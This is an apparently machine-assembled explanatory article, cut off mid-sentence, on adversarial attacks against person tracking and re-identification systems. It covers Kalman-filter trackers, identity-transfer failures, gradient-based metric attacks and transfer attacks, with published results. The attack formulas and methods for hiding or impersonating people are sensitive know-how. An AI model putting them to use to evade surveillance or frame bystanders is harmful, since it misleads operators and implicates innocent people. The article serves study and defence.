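# Adversarial attacks on visual person tracking and re-identification

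## How a camera system follows a person, and how it can fail

Visual person tracking means automatically following people through video. A computer finds the people in each frame and links each one to a person in the previous frame, building a path for everyone in view. Where several cameras cover a site, a related technique called person re-identification (re-ID) compares appearances to find the same person in another camera's footage or at another time of day. Surveillance systems, self-driving cars and drones use versions of this technology.

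An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a camera system err. The attacker may alter pixels in the video, wear a printed pattern, shine light on a scene or simply walk in an unusual way. The system may then lose the person, follow something else, or give one person's identity to another. Many attacks that look very effective on a single image do far less damage to a running tracker, because trackers have several mechanisms for recovering from errors.

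### Detection, prediction and matching

As a woman walks across a station concourse under one camera, a detector (a neural network trained to find people) draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around her in each frame and gives it a confidence score. The detector processes each frame independently, so the tracker has to link her box in frame 200 to her box in frame 201.

This two-stage design is called tracking-by-detection. The simplest influential example is SORT, which Bewley, Ge and colleagues built from a modern detector and two much older algorithms (*Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, 2016). SORT is still in use. *Autonomous AI Surveillance* (2025) describes a monitoring system that uses it to track faces, phones and signs of sleep.

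For each person, SORT keeps seven numbers: the centre of the box (two coordinates), its area, its aspect ratio, and the rates at which the first three change. A Kalman filter adds the rates to the current values to predict the box in the next frame. When a detection arrives, the filter moves its prediction part of the way towards the detected position. Suppose the woman's box has moved 4 pixels to the right per frame and is now at 200. The filter predicts 204. If the detector finds her at 208, the new estimate falls between the two and the estimated speed goes up a little. If the detector misses her, the filter keeps moving the box at the old speed.

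The tracker now has a set of predicted boxes and a set of detected ones, and it has to pair them. This step is association. SORT scores each possible pair by intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area of overlap of } A \text{ and } B}{\text{area of their union}}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. SORT uses the negative IoU as the cost of pairing a detection with a track, then runs the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. Because the algorithm minimizes the total, a detection does not always go to the track it overlaps most, and an attacker can exploit this just by walking. SORT also rejects any pair whose overlap falls below a minimum.

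The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) gives pseudocode for how a tracker updates its tracks after matching. The tracker adds each matched detection to its track and resets that track's count of lost frames. For each unmatched track, it adds one to the count and deletes the track when the count reaches a limit. Each unmatched detection starts a new track.

Bewley and colleagues set this limit to one frame, partly because assuming constant speed predicts people's movement poorly and partly because re-identification was outside the scope of their work. A single frame without a detection therefore ends the woman's track, and the tracker gives her a new number when it detects her again.

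### Adding a memory for appearance

Wojke, Bewley and Paulus (2017), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric*, attacked this weakness. Their version, Deep SORT, runs a re-ID network on every detected box and gets back an embedding, here a list of 128 numbers that places similar-looking people close together. Each track stores its last 100 embeddings. The cost of giving detection $j$ to track $i$ becomes

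$$c_{ij}=\lambda\, d^{(1)}_{ij}+(1-\lambda)\, d^{(2)}_{ij}$$

Here $d^{(1)}$ measures how far the detection lies from the Kalman prediction, scaled by the filter's uncertainty (the squared Mahalanobis distance), and $d^{(2)}$ is the smallest cosine distance between the new embedding and any stored embedding. The tracker rules out any pair that exceeds the cut-off for either distance.

In their benchmark tests, Wojke and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0, so appearance alone ranked the candidates and motion was used only to rule some out. This motion check should still give some protection against an attacker. Someone who changes only the appearance features that the network extracts would struggle to transfer her number to a person on the far side of the concourse.

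Deep SORT also keeps a track for up to 30 frames without a match, and it runs a final round of matching by IoU to recover people whose appearance has changed abruptly since the previous frame. Identity switches on the test videos fell by about 45%, from 1,423 to 781, but false positives rose from 8,698 to 12,852. Wojke and colleagues attribute most of the false positives to stray detections on static scenery, which long-lived tracks pick up more easily.

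Some later systems do not use appearance. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) tested six trackers. All six predict motion with a Kalman filter or a variant of one, and three ran without appearance features. Wang and colleagues say that systems may rely on motion because privacy rules, awkward camera angles and low resolution can make identifying features unavailable.

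### Following one marked target

A single-object tracker follows only one target. An operator draws a rectangle around the target in the first frame, and the tracker follows whatever is inside it, whether a person, a dog or a car, without needing a detector for that kind of object.

The clearest example is SiamFC, a tracker designed to be as simple as possible (Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues, 2016, *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking*). It crops a 127-by-127-pixel template of the target from the first frame. In every new frame, it crops a 255-by-255-pixel search area centred on the target's last position and passes both crops through the same network. It then slides the template's features across those of the search area, which produces a 17-by-17 grid of similarity scores, one for each candidate position. SiamFC weights this grid to penalise large jumps and takes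 the position with the highest score as the target's new location.

SiamFC never updates the template and keeps no other record of past appearances. This helps under attack because a false target cannot contaminate the template. The weak point is the search area, which moves with the tracker's last predicted position, so one wrong prediction shifts where the tracker searches next.

### Searching across cameras

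When the woman leaves by the north exit, her track ends, and the camera outside starts a new track with a different number. To link the two tracks, a re-ID system takes an image of her as the query, measures the distance between the query's embedding and that of every stored image in the gallery, and ranks the gallery images from nearest to farthest.

Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* that engineers usually train re-ID networks as classifiers, with one class for each person in the training set. They then discard the classes and keep only the embedding, because the people in a real search were not in the training set. Pushing an image across a class boundary may therefore leave the distances between images much as they were, so an attack on re-ID has to target those distances directly.

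### How an adversarial example works

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs with small changes, chosen to do the most harm, that lead a model to give a confident wrong answer. Research on tracking uses the term more loosely for any input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model err. The change is called a perturbation.

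Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny changes can fool a model because their effects add up across many pixels. A simple model might multiply each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and add up the results. If an attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour crop of a pedestrian 128 pixels high and 64 wide holds 24,576 values. With $\epsilon$ at 1% of the brightness range and an average weight size of 0.01, the sum grows by about 2.5.

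Deep networks are only piecewise linear at best, and this account of them has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) put it to the test and found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The recipe that came out of the theory works anyway. It is the fast gradient sign method:

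$$X^{adv}=X+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X,y)\big)$$

The image is $X$ and its true label is $y$. The loss $J$ is high when the network gets the label wrong, and the gradient $\nabla_X J$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. The attacker moves every value once in that direction, by exactly $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned the single step into many small ones:

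$$X_0=X,\qquad X_{N+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{X_N+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X_N,y)\big)\big\}$$

The attacker recomputes the gradient after each step of size $\alpha$. Clipping keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of the original and within the valid range of 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues compared this iterative attack with the one-step attack on 50,000 photographs, using the image classifier Inception v3. The one-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest $\epsilon$, but larger values reduced it little further until $\epsilon$ reached 32. Above that, the attack began to ruin the image for human viewers too. The iterative attack made finer changes and caused more errors, at least for $\epsilon$ below 48.

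Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, so they replace the true label with the desired one and lower $J$ instead of raising it. In re-ID, the distance between two embeddings replaces $J$, and the attacker raises it to hide a person or lowers it to make her resemble someone else.

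### What the attacker knows and controls

A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute these gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks this access, and commonly builds the attack on a substitute model instead. The attack may still work on the target model because of transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool others. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that networks with different architectures and different training data often fail on the same examples.

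Papers define "white-box" and "black-box" differently. Bai and colleagues use "white-box" to mean access to the weights of the re-ID network under attack, while Wang and colleagues use it to mean knowledge of the tracking algorithm. A black-box attacker usually still has some information. In Wang and colleagues' work, this attacker knows the camera's position and direction and can watch the target.

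A digital attack edits the image or video stream, so the attacker needs access to it. A physical attack changes something in front of the lens. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial pictures on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier, even though the pictures had not been specially prepared for printing and photographing. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, however, Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) argue that faint perturbations fade quickly under real imaging conditions, and that physical attacks on people need bold, printable patterns instead.

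The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Kurakin and colleagues used a phone to photograph flat sheets, roughly head-on, in normal indoor light. A pedestrian bends and turns, walks towards and away from the camera, and may pass several cameras with different lenses. The experiment was close to a best case for the attacker, so its success is weak evidence that an attack would work on a moving person thirty metres away.

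Some physical attacks use no pattern. Wang and colleagues study an attacker who only walks, so the detector receives only genuine images and draws every box correctly.

### Which failures outlast the attack

Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that researchers should judge attacks by their effect on the whole system over time, because blinding a detector for one frame may achieve little if the system then recovers the person's identity. Recovery varies considerably with the kind of failure.

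A **missed detection** occurs when the detector fails to find a person who is in view. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* why this often doesn't make the tracker lose the person. At the settings recommended for video at 30 frames per second, the tracker keeps an unmatched track for 60 frames. An attacker therefore has to fool the detector in 60 consecutive frames to erase the track, which they estimate requires a success rate of at least 98% per frame. If anything, that estimate is too low, because if frames were independent, an attack with a 98% success rate would fool the detector 60 times in a row only about 30% of the time ($0.98^{60}\approx 0.30$). But frames are not independent, and a pattern that hides a person in one frame will probably hide them in the next, which helps the attacker.

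The figure also depends on the tracker's settings. SORT's original limit is one frame, so a single missed detection can end a track, while Deep SORT allows 30. If the detections resume within the limit and the woman has stayed close to her predicted path, the tracker gives her the old number back. Otherwise it assigns her a new one.

**Drift** occurs when the tracker's box slides off the person and onto the background or another person. A tracker like SiamFC can recover if the person is still inside the search area when the attack stops, since the template is intact and she should again score well against it. Once she is outside that area, the tracker can recover only if she happens to walk back in, because it doesn't search the rest of the frame.

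In a multi-object tracker, the detector keeps finding people wherever they are, so drift happens differently. Jia and colleagues showed in road scenes that one displaced false box can give a track a false speed. The track may then continue for up to 60 frames with no object under it. Even after the detector finds the real object again, the tracker doesn't start a new track for it until it has been visible for six frames in a row. Attacking one frame can thus cause about two seconds of error, though it often takes two or three frames to push the track far enough.

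In an **identity switch**, the tracker still draws a box around the woman, but her number changes. Neither SORT nor Deep SORT revises old assignments, so her record stays split unless a later re-ID search joins the two parts. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) reports a success rate above 95% against two pedestrian trackers, FairMOT and ByteTrack, after altering only four frames on average, and the tracking stayed wrong in the frames that followed. Switches also happen without an attacker (Deep SORT's own results include 781), so a switch alone is weak evidence of an attack.

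In an **identity transfer**, the tracker gives one person's number to somebody else. In Wang and colleagues' definition, the attacker has number $a$ up to some moment, and the target has it from then on. An operator who has flagged number $a$ as a suspect is then watching a bystander. If the two people swap numbers, no track ends or begins, so the track list looks normal.

This failure also becomes harder to reverse with each frame, because the tracker corrects the Kalman filter with the bystander's position and adds the bystander's embedding to the track's memory. Deep SORT stores 100 embeddings per track, so at 30 frames per second, a little over three seconds of matches replace all of the suspect's embeddings. Until then, the tracker could in principle use the old embeddings to reassign the number to the suspect, if the two people stay close enough to pass the motion cut-off.

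**Failed re-ID match.** The woman's images no longer come up when an operator searches for her. Re-ID keeps no state between comparisons, so a clean image taken after the attack should match as well as before. But altered images already in the gallery will keep failing to match until someone replaces or cleans them.

**Impersonation** occurs when the system ranks the attacker's image as a match for another person the attacker has chosen. Here too, new, unaltered images correct the comparison, but by then a door may have opened, or an operator may have merged two people's movements into one file.

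### Scores and test data

Re-ID researchers mostly report two figures. Rank-1 is the share of queries for which the top result shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) takes the whole list into account. Suppose the gallery holds three images of the woman, and they rank 1st, 3rd and 6th. The precision at those places is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which averages to 0.72, and mAP is the mean of such averages over all queries. If an attack moves the first image down to second place and the other two stay where they were, the average falls only to 0.56, but this query's contribution to rank-1 drops from 1 to 0. Rank-1 can therefore exaggerate the effect of a small change in the ranking.

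Two datasets recur in this work, Market-1501 and DukeMTMC-reID. Market-1501 contains 1,501 people. Bai and colleagues train on 750 of them (12,936 images) and test on the other 751, with 3,368 queries against a gallery of 19,732 images. DukeMTMC-reID has 36,411 images from eight cameras, with 2,228 queries and a gallery of 17,661. It is the harder of the two. Before any attack, the same baseline network reached a rank-1 accuracy of 91.3% on Market-1501 and 82.9% on DukeMTMC-reID. Duke University reportedly withdrew the underlying footage in 2019.

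The usual test for tracking is MOTChallenge, a series of pedestrian videos released in editions such as MOT15, MOT16, MOT17 and MOT20. The seven test sequences of MOT16 range from street-level scenes with a moving camera to surveillance views from above.

The older main score, multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), is 1 minus the ratio of errors (missed people, false boxes and identity switches) to true boxes. IDF1 measures how consistently each person keeps one number. It is the number of correctly identified detections divided by the average of the numbers of true and predicted detections. Suppose the woman is in view for 100 frames and the tracker boxes her in all of them, as number 7 for the first 60 and as number 9 for the rest. MOTA is 99% because there is only one error, the identity switch. IDF1 is 60% because only the 60 frames under number 7 count as correct. An attack on identity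 can therefore greatly reduce IDF1 while barely changing MOTA. On MOT17, the unattacked trackers in the comparison by Wang and colleagues have IDF1 scores from 76.9 for SORT to 82.3 for StrongSORT, a later system with appearance features.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's own definition of success. Definitions vary, so a 90% rate under one may be a weaker result than a 50% rate under another. Jia and colleagues count a success once the object no longer attaches to its original track, whatever happens to it afterwards. Wang and colleagues are stricter in simulation, where the two people's numbers must swap and stay swapped. In tests with human walkers and a real camera, they count a success if either number is assigned to the wrong person.

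## Changing an image so that re-identification no longer matches the person

Suppose an operator has one picture of the woman on the concourse and searches the other cameras' stored images for her. If an attacker has changed the pixel values in her picture or in the stored images by amounts too small to notice, the search returns strangers. This is easy for an attacker who has a copy of the network. However, the standard attack on a classifier works rather poorly here because a re-ID search doesn't use classes.

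### Why a wrong class can leave the match intact

During training, the network's last layer turns each embedding into a score for each person in the training set, and the person with the highest score is the predicted class. The boundary between two classes consists of the embeddings that score equally for both. A classification attack can succeed by moving an embedding a short distance across a boundary.

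An attack can change an image's predicted class without stopping a search from finding the same person. In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers, and an image is in class A if the first is larger and class B if the second is larger. Two pictures of a woman have the embeddings (5.2, 5.0) and (5.3, 4.9), and a stranger's picture has (1.0, 6.0). An attack that moves the woman's first picture to (5.0, 5.1) changes its class from A to B. Its distance from her second picture grows from 0.14 to 0.36, but the stranger's picture is still 4.1 away, so a search with the altered picture still finds her.

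Bai and colleagues illustrate a related case, in which the attack moves two images across the same class boundary. Both are then misclassified, but the distance between them hardly changes.

The woman was not in the training set, so there is also no correct class to move her picture away from. An attacker can instead use the class that the network predicts for her, as *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) does with re-ID queries. This moves her picture away from the training-set person who scores highest for it. It may also move the picture far from her other pictures, but the loss does not require this.

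### Attacking the distance

Bai and colleagues therefore drop the training loss and attack the distance that the search relies on. Write $f(p)$ for the embedding of the query and $f(x)$ for that of a gallery image. Their first loss is the squared Euclidean distance:

$$d(p,x)=\lVert f(p)-f(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The second is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(p,x)=\big(f(p)-f(x)\big)^{\top}M\,\big(f(p)-f(x)\big)$$

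Here $M$ is a square matrix that can give some coordinates more weight than others and account for coordinates that vary together. It must be positive semidefinite so that no distance is negative. If $M$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the Euclidean one.

The attacker can differentiate either distance with respect to every pixel value, so the fast gradient sign method needs only a new loss:

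$$x^{adv}=x\pm\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial d(p,x)}{\partial x}\right)$$

With the plus sign, the attack moves a picture of the right person down the search results, and with the minus sign it moves a picture of somebody else up, which is impersonation. Bai and colleagues show a search for a woman that returns altered pictures of men, but they give only example result lists and no success rate. They also note that an attacker who only wants to hide someone can't tell in advance who will appear at the top instead.

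The same substitution works for faces. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) starts from attack code written for classifiers and changes its objective, because a face encoder in practical use has no classification layer and its embeddings are only compared by distance.

### How far a faint change can move an embedding

Take the same 128-by-64 colour crop of 24,576 values as before, and suppose one coordinate of the embedding were simply a weighted sum of them, with pixel values running from 0 to 1 and an average absolute weight of 0.001. If the attacker moves every value by 5/255, about 2% of the brightness range, in the direction that raises the sum, the coordinate shifts by:

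$$\Delta z=\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|=\frac{5}{255}\times 24{,}576\times 0.001\approx 0.48$$

Bai and colleagues scale their embeddings to length 1, so no coordinate can exceed 1. A shift of 0.48 is therefore large, although the comparison is loose because the scaling comes after the sum. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically shift the coordinate by only about 0.003, because most of their contributions would cancel. This is why ordinary camera noise does little harm, even at a strength where a calculated change does a lot.

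Real networks are less obliging. The best direction changes as the image changes, and one pattern must serve every coordinate at once, of which an embedding may have 2,048. For the squared Euclidean distance, the gradient settles the compromise like this:

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial x}=2\sum_k\big(f_k(x)-f_k(p)\big)\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x}$$

Each coordinate $k$ contributes in proportion to the gap that already exists between the two images. The attack widens existing differences first.

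### What the attack did to the networks of 2019

Bai and colleagues tested this on Market-1501. Their main target was ResNet-50, a common image network, trained as a classifier. For each search, they changed pixel values in the gallery images by at most 5 on the 0-to-255 scale, in about six steps. The network's mAP fell from 77.52% to 0.367%. A classification attack using the same iterative method reduced it to 52.93%, a loss of almost a third. Crossing class boundaries therefore disturbs distances somewhat, but the search still mostly works.

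The mAP of 0.367% compares with roughly 0.1% to 0.2% for a randomly ordered gallery. The average distance between a query and its true matches rose from 0.80 to 1.42. If these are plain distances rather than squared ones, 1.42 is about the distance between two perpendicular embeddings of length 1.

The one-step version of the attack left 7.05%, and a third version, the momentum method, left 0.757%. The momentum method keeps a running total of past gradients, which reduces the effect of any single unusual one.

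All of these figures are for an attacker who has the network's weights. Accuracy fell much less when Bai and colleagues gave the same altered gallery (from the iterative attack) to other networks. The mAP fell from 78.21% on clean images to 25.12% for ResNeXt-50, and from 79.08% to 29.42% for DenseNet-121. Even for a second ResNet-50, with the same architecture as the first, it fell only from 67.86% to 24.11%. This second network was trained with a triplet loss, which directly pulls images of one person together and pushes other people away. Knowing the architecture is thus much less useful than having the weights.

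HACNN and Mancs, two more complex networks of the time, scored 43.51% and 34.68% under attack, compared with 75.28% and 82.50% on clean images. Both use attention modules, which give some parts of a picture more weight than others. Bai and colleagues suspect that these modules help the networks resist the attacks, but say the cause is unclear. A simpler explanation is that they built the attacks on plain networks, which are more similar to other plain networks than to HACNN and Mancs.

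An attacker who lacks the target network's weights is more likely to succeed by attacking several other networks at once. Bai and colleagues averaged the distances from three of their four basic networks, altered the gallery images to raise that average, and tested the fourth network. This reduced the main ResNet-50's mAP to 14.94%, compared with 22.29% under the best single-network attack. HACNN's lowest mAP fell from 37.98% to 30.45%. The combined attack was weaker against the networks it was computed on. Its iterative version left those three with a joint mAP of about 4%, whereas attacks on one network alone had left well under 1%.

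Changing the distance measure also helps the defender a little. Bai and colleagues replaced the Euclidean distance with XQDA, a learned Mahalanobis distance. Accuracy was higher when they attacked one distance and searched with the other than when they used the same distance for both. They treat the switch as a mild form of black-box attack. A Mahalanobis distance is a Euclidean distance taken after a linear transformation of the embeddings, so an attack that separates two images under one will usually separate them under the other. The protection also depends on the attacker not knowing which distance the system uses. XQDA did slightly worse on clean images, with an mAP of 75.86%.

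### Pushing away, pulling towards, and doing without a second picture

Bai and colleagues attack the distance between two pictures, so they need a second picture to measure from, and they use the query. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020), in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, call such a reference picture a guide and examine what an attacker can do with many guides, one, or none. They alter the query rather than the gallery.

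A pushing guide is another picture of the same person, and the attack increases the distance from it. One such guide can be enough to separate the altered image $\hat{x}$ from all of the person's pictures, because of the triangle inequality. For a guide $g$ and any other picture $x_j$ of the woman,

$$D(\hat{x},x_j)\ \ge\ D(\hat{x},g)-D(x_j,g)$$

If the attack puts the altered image 1.4 away from the guide, and the guide is 0.5 from another picture of the same person, then by the triangle inequality the altered image is at least 0.9 from that picture. The triangle inequality holds for Euclidean distance but not for squared Euclidean or cosine distance, though all three rank images in the same order when embeddings have length 1.

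A push can be inefficient, though, because if it moves the embedding into an empty region, the woman's own pictures may remain the nearest ones even after the embedding has moved a long way. A pulling guide, which is a picture of somebody else, moves the embedding toward a region that contains many other pictures. Used alone, however, it can bring the altered image close to the stranger without moving it far from the woman.

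#### With no other picture

Pictures of strangers are easy to get, but Bouniot and colleagues point out that more pictures of the same person may be hard or impossible to get. For this case they propose the self-metric attack, which uses the original image as the pushing guide, meaning the image that the altered copy is moved away from.

This attack fails if it starts from an unmodified copy of the original image. With the original as the reference, every difference between the two embeddings in the gradient formula above is zero, so the whole sum is zero. The sign of zero is also zero, so the image never changes, however many steps the attacker takes. The same happens with cosine distance, because an image's distance from itself is the minimum, and a smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum. The unsquared Euclidean distance has a sharp corner at that point, so its gradient is undefined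 there.

Bouniot and colleagues avoid this problem by adding random noise, within the limit $\epsilon$, before the first step. The two embeddings then differ slightly, so the gradient has a direction. The gradient may be tiny, but the method uses only its sign, so the first step is still full-sized. After that, the attack makes whatever change the embedding is most sensitive to, with no information about who else is in the gallery.

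The attack of Bai and colleagues doesn't need this trick, because its query and gallery images are different photographs from the start.

#### With many pictures

The furthest-negative attack is for an attacker with a whole collection. It first averages the embeddings of each person in the collection and finds the person whose average is furthest from the image under attack. Then it pushes away from all available pictures of the right person and pulls towards all those of the furthest one:

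$$\Delta=\sum_{g\,\in\,\text{same person}}\frac{\partial D(f(\hat{x}),f(g))}{\partial \hat{x}}-\sum_{g\,\in\,\text{furthest person}}\frac{\partial D(f(\hat{x}),f(g))}{\partial \hat{x}}$$

The iterative method then uses $\Delta$ as its gradient. Computing $\Delta$ from several pictures of each person makes it less dependent on the oddities of any single picture.

The table gives the mAP on Market-1501 of a ResNet-50 trained as a classifier, after 15 attack steps with a limit of 5/255 on the total change to each pixel. The opposite-direction attack, an older method that also needs no second picture, moves the image's embedding towards the vector pointing the opposite way.

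| Attack on the query | Needs other pictures | mAP, Euclidean distance | mAP, cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 76.02% | 77.53% |
| Opposite-direction | No | 43.73% | 75.65% |
| Single guide, after Bai and colleagues | Yes | 3.20% | 0.21% |
| Self-metric | No | 2.34% | 0.26% |
| Furthest-negative | Yes | 0.53% | 0.07% |

In the table, the self-metric attack matches the single-guide attack without using a second picture, so an attacker who has the model's weights hardly needs another image of the target. Computing time is also little obstacle, since even the furthest-negative attack took less than a tenth of a second per picture on one graphics card.

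The single-guide score of 3.20% looks much weaker than the 0.367% that Bai and colleagues reported, probably mostly because of scaling. They normalized their embeddings to length 1, which makes Euclidean and cosine distances rank images identically, so the cosine column is the fairer comparison.

The opposite-direction attack did some damage under Euclidean distance and almost none under cosine distance. If Bouniot and colleagues ran the attack with the same distance they used for testing, a zero gradient at the starting point may also explain the weak cosine result. The attack pushes an embedding toward its own negative, and the gradient of cosine distance is zero between vectors that point in exactly opposite directions.

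The furthest-negative score of 0.07% is lower than random shuffling would give because the attack sends the woman's pictures towards the end of the list, as pulling towards the least similar person should. Bouniot and colleagues found that the furthest person consistently worked better than a random one, that pulling beat pushing only when the limit was about 5 or higher, and that combining the two always beat either alone. However, they measured success by mAP, which falls furthest when every true match is ranked low. An attacker who only needs the first few results to be wrong might do just as well by pulling towards a stranger who looks fairly similar, and would not have to move the embedding as far.

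The experiment also favoured the attacker, because the guide images came from the test queries and so were taken by the same cameras at the same site. An attacker who had only holiday photographs of the target would have poorer guides, though the self-metric result suggests that this would matter little.

### Who could alter these images?

In most systems, the operator's cameras capture the gallery images and the operator stores them, so an outsider would have to break into the video stream or the database to change them. An intruder with that access could instead delete the records, although a faintly altered record is harder to notice than a missing one. She would also have to alter every stored picture of herself, because one unaltered picture is enough for a search to find her.

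Bai and colleagues gave their attacker a further advantage by computing each altered gallery against the same queries that would search it. A real intruder would have to alter the gallery's pictures of her before the search, without knowing the query. The triangle inequality reduces this problem, since pushing those pictures away from any clean photograph of her should also push them away from other photographs of her.

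Altering the query takes less work because it is a single image, and changing it spoils the whole search. But an operator normally takes the query from recorded footage, so an outsider faces the same problem of getting access to that footage. An outsider can supply an altered query only where the operator accepts pictures from others, such as a photograph from a member of the public or a file from another organisation. Even then, the attack works only until somebody searches with a different picture.

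Every white-box result here assumes that the attacker has access to both the image and the network's weights. The attacker also computes the change for the exact pixel values that the network will receive, and any later cropping, resizing or compression alters those values.

A stranger walking past the camera could not realistically carry out either version of the attack. An insider could carry out both, and someone who supplies the query photograph could carry out the query version. The most practical use may be one that Bai and colleagues mention, protecting people with sensitive identities from being tracked. The keeper of the images could then alter them openly. Otherwise, the results are best read as a measure of how fragile the embedding is. Physical attacks have to exploit the same weakness by more difficult means.

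### Newer attacks and newer networks

Much recent work still tests ResNet-50, so it provides little evidence about newer designs. In *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report results for an undefended ResNet-50. On Market-1501, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the furthest-negative attack reduces mAP from 78.49% to 0.20% and rank-1 accuracy from 92.01% to 0.17%, while the self-metric attack reduces mAP to 0.27%. On DukeMTMC-reID, the furthest-negative attack reduces rank-1 accuracy from 83.80% to zero.

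Sattar, Bukhari and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial AI through Frequency-Domain Imperceptible Attack on Person Re-Identification*, try to make the change less visible. They treat a picture as a sum of coarse and fine waves of brightness and alter the strength of those waves instead of the pixels. They use the gradient of a triplet loss to choose the direction of the change, so this is also an attack on distances. On Market-1501, their best version cut a ResNet-50's rank-1 accuracy from 91.42% to 7.36% and left an mAP of 3.96%. The pixel attacks above do more damage, but the two kinds of limits on the change are not comparable. When Sattar and colleagues adjusted several attacks to do similar damage, the pictures altered by their versions matched the originals better than, or nearly as well as, those altered by ordinary pixel attacks. They list as limitations that the attack needs full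 access to the model and is purely digital, and they report weaker effects on unseen networks.

In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026) attack OSNet, a compact network designed for re-ID, by pasting a computed patch onto the query image. The patch lowers the cosine similarity between the patched and original images, and OSNet's mAP on Market-1501 falls from 90% to 0.4%. The patch is visible and has no limit on how much it can change each pixel, so this result isn't comparable with those for faint changes. A random patch lowers the mAP to 75% because it covers part of the person. Shrinking the computed patch to a third of its size lets the mAP recover to as much as 60%.

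Claudel and colleagues found impersonation harder. Their loss function has one term to increase similarity to the target and another to decrease similarity to the source. On a ResNet-50, average similarity to the target rose from 66% to 77%, while similarity to the source's own picture fell from 85% to 76%, so the patched images were on average about equally similar to both people. They count an attempt as successful when similarity to the target passes a set threshold, and 54% of attempts did.

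TransReID uses a transformer, an architecture that relates every part of an image to every other part. In *Look Closer to Your Enemy*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) used a second network, trained to produce perturbations, to alter TransReID's query images. The model's mAP on Market-1501 fell from 89.0% to 0.9%, while an earlier generator of the same kind reduced it to 6.5%. Both generators could change each pixel value by up to 16, more than three times the limit that Bai and colleagues used, so the test doesn't show whether a transformer would better resist a fainter change.

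HACNN was in the same test, and its mAP dropped from 75.3% to 1.2%. The resilience that Bai and colleagues observed evidently does not hold when the attack is built on HACNN itself, at least at this larger limit. CLIP-ReID, which builds on a model trained on images and text, also loses much of its accuracy in *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (2025). That paper used a transfer attack, so an attacker with CLIP-ReID's own weights would probably do more damage.

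## Fooling a re-identification model the attacker has never seen

An attacker who gives an operator an altered photograph rarely has the weights of the search network, so they have to compute the perturbation on a substitute network, called the surrogate. In tests by Bai and colleagues, such perturbations were much less effective than white-box ones, and researchers have since designed attacks to close that gap.

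### Why a perturbation fits the network it came from

In the earlier example of a coordinate that is a weighted sum of pixel values, an attacker who knew the weights could shift it by 0.48. Suppose the attacker has only the surrogate's weights $w_i$, and the target has other weights $w'_i$ of the same average size $m$. The same perturbation then shifts the target's coordinate by

$$\Delta z'=\epsilon\sum_i w'_i\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\approx(2q-1)\,\epsilon\, n\, m$$

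where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $q$ is the share of them for which the two networks' weights have the same sign. (The approximation assumes that large weights agree no more often than small ones.) If $q$ is 60%, the shift is about 0.096, a fifth of the original. If $q$ is 50%, the contributions cancel and the attack does no more than random noise would. But even a fifth is about 30 times the typical effect of noise, so two networks need to agree only a little for part of the attack to survive.

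Some of the agreement between re-ID networks comes from the task, since any of them has to respond to the colour of a coat. Each network's weights also reflect accidents of its own training. An attack computed on one network, the surrogate, exploits both, because its loss measures only how that network responds. Subramanyam (2023), in *Meta Generative Attack on Person Reidentification*, attributes much of the poor transfer to the pixels with the largest gradients, which do most to lower the attack's loss but are also closely tied to the surrogate.

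The target model may have the same architecture as the surrogate but be trained on footage from other cameras, or have a different architecture trained on the same footage. It may also use another type of sensor, such as infrared. An attack can do very well against one of these differences and badly against another, so each is a separate test. An outsider attacking a real site should expect new cameras and a new architecture together.

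### A generator trained to spoil rankings

The distance attacks described earlier compute new gradients for every picture. The deep mis-ranking attack, which Hongjun Wang and colleagues published in 2020, instead uses a generator network that produces a perturbation for each picture in one pass. The attacker trains the generator against the surrogate, then freezes it and applies it to new pictures and new targets.

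Its main loss reverses the one that often trains re-ID networks. In the form that Subramanyam gives,

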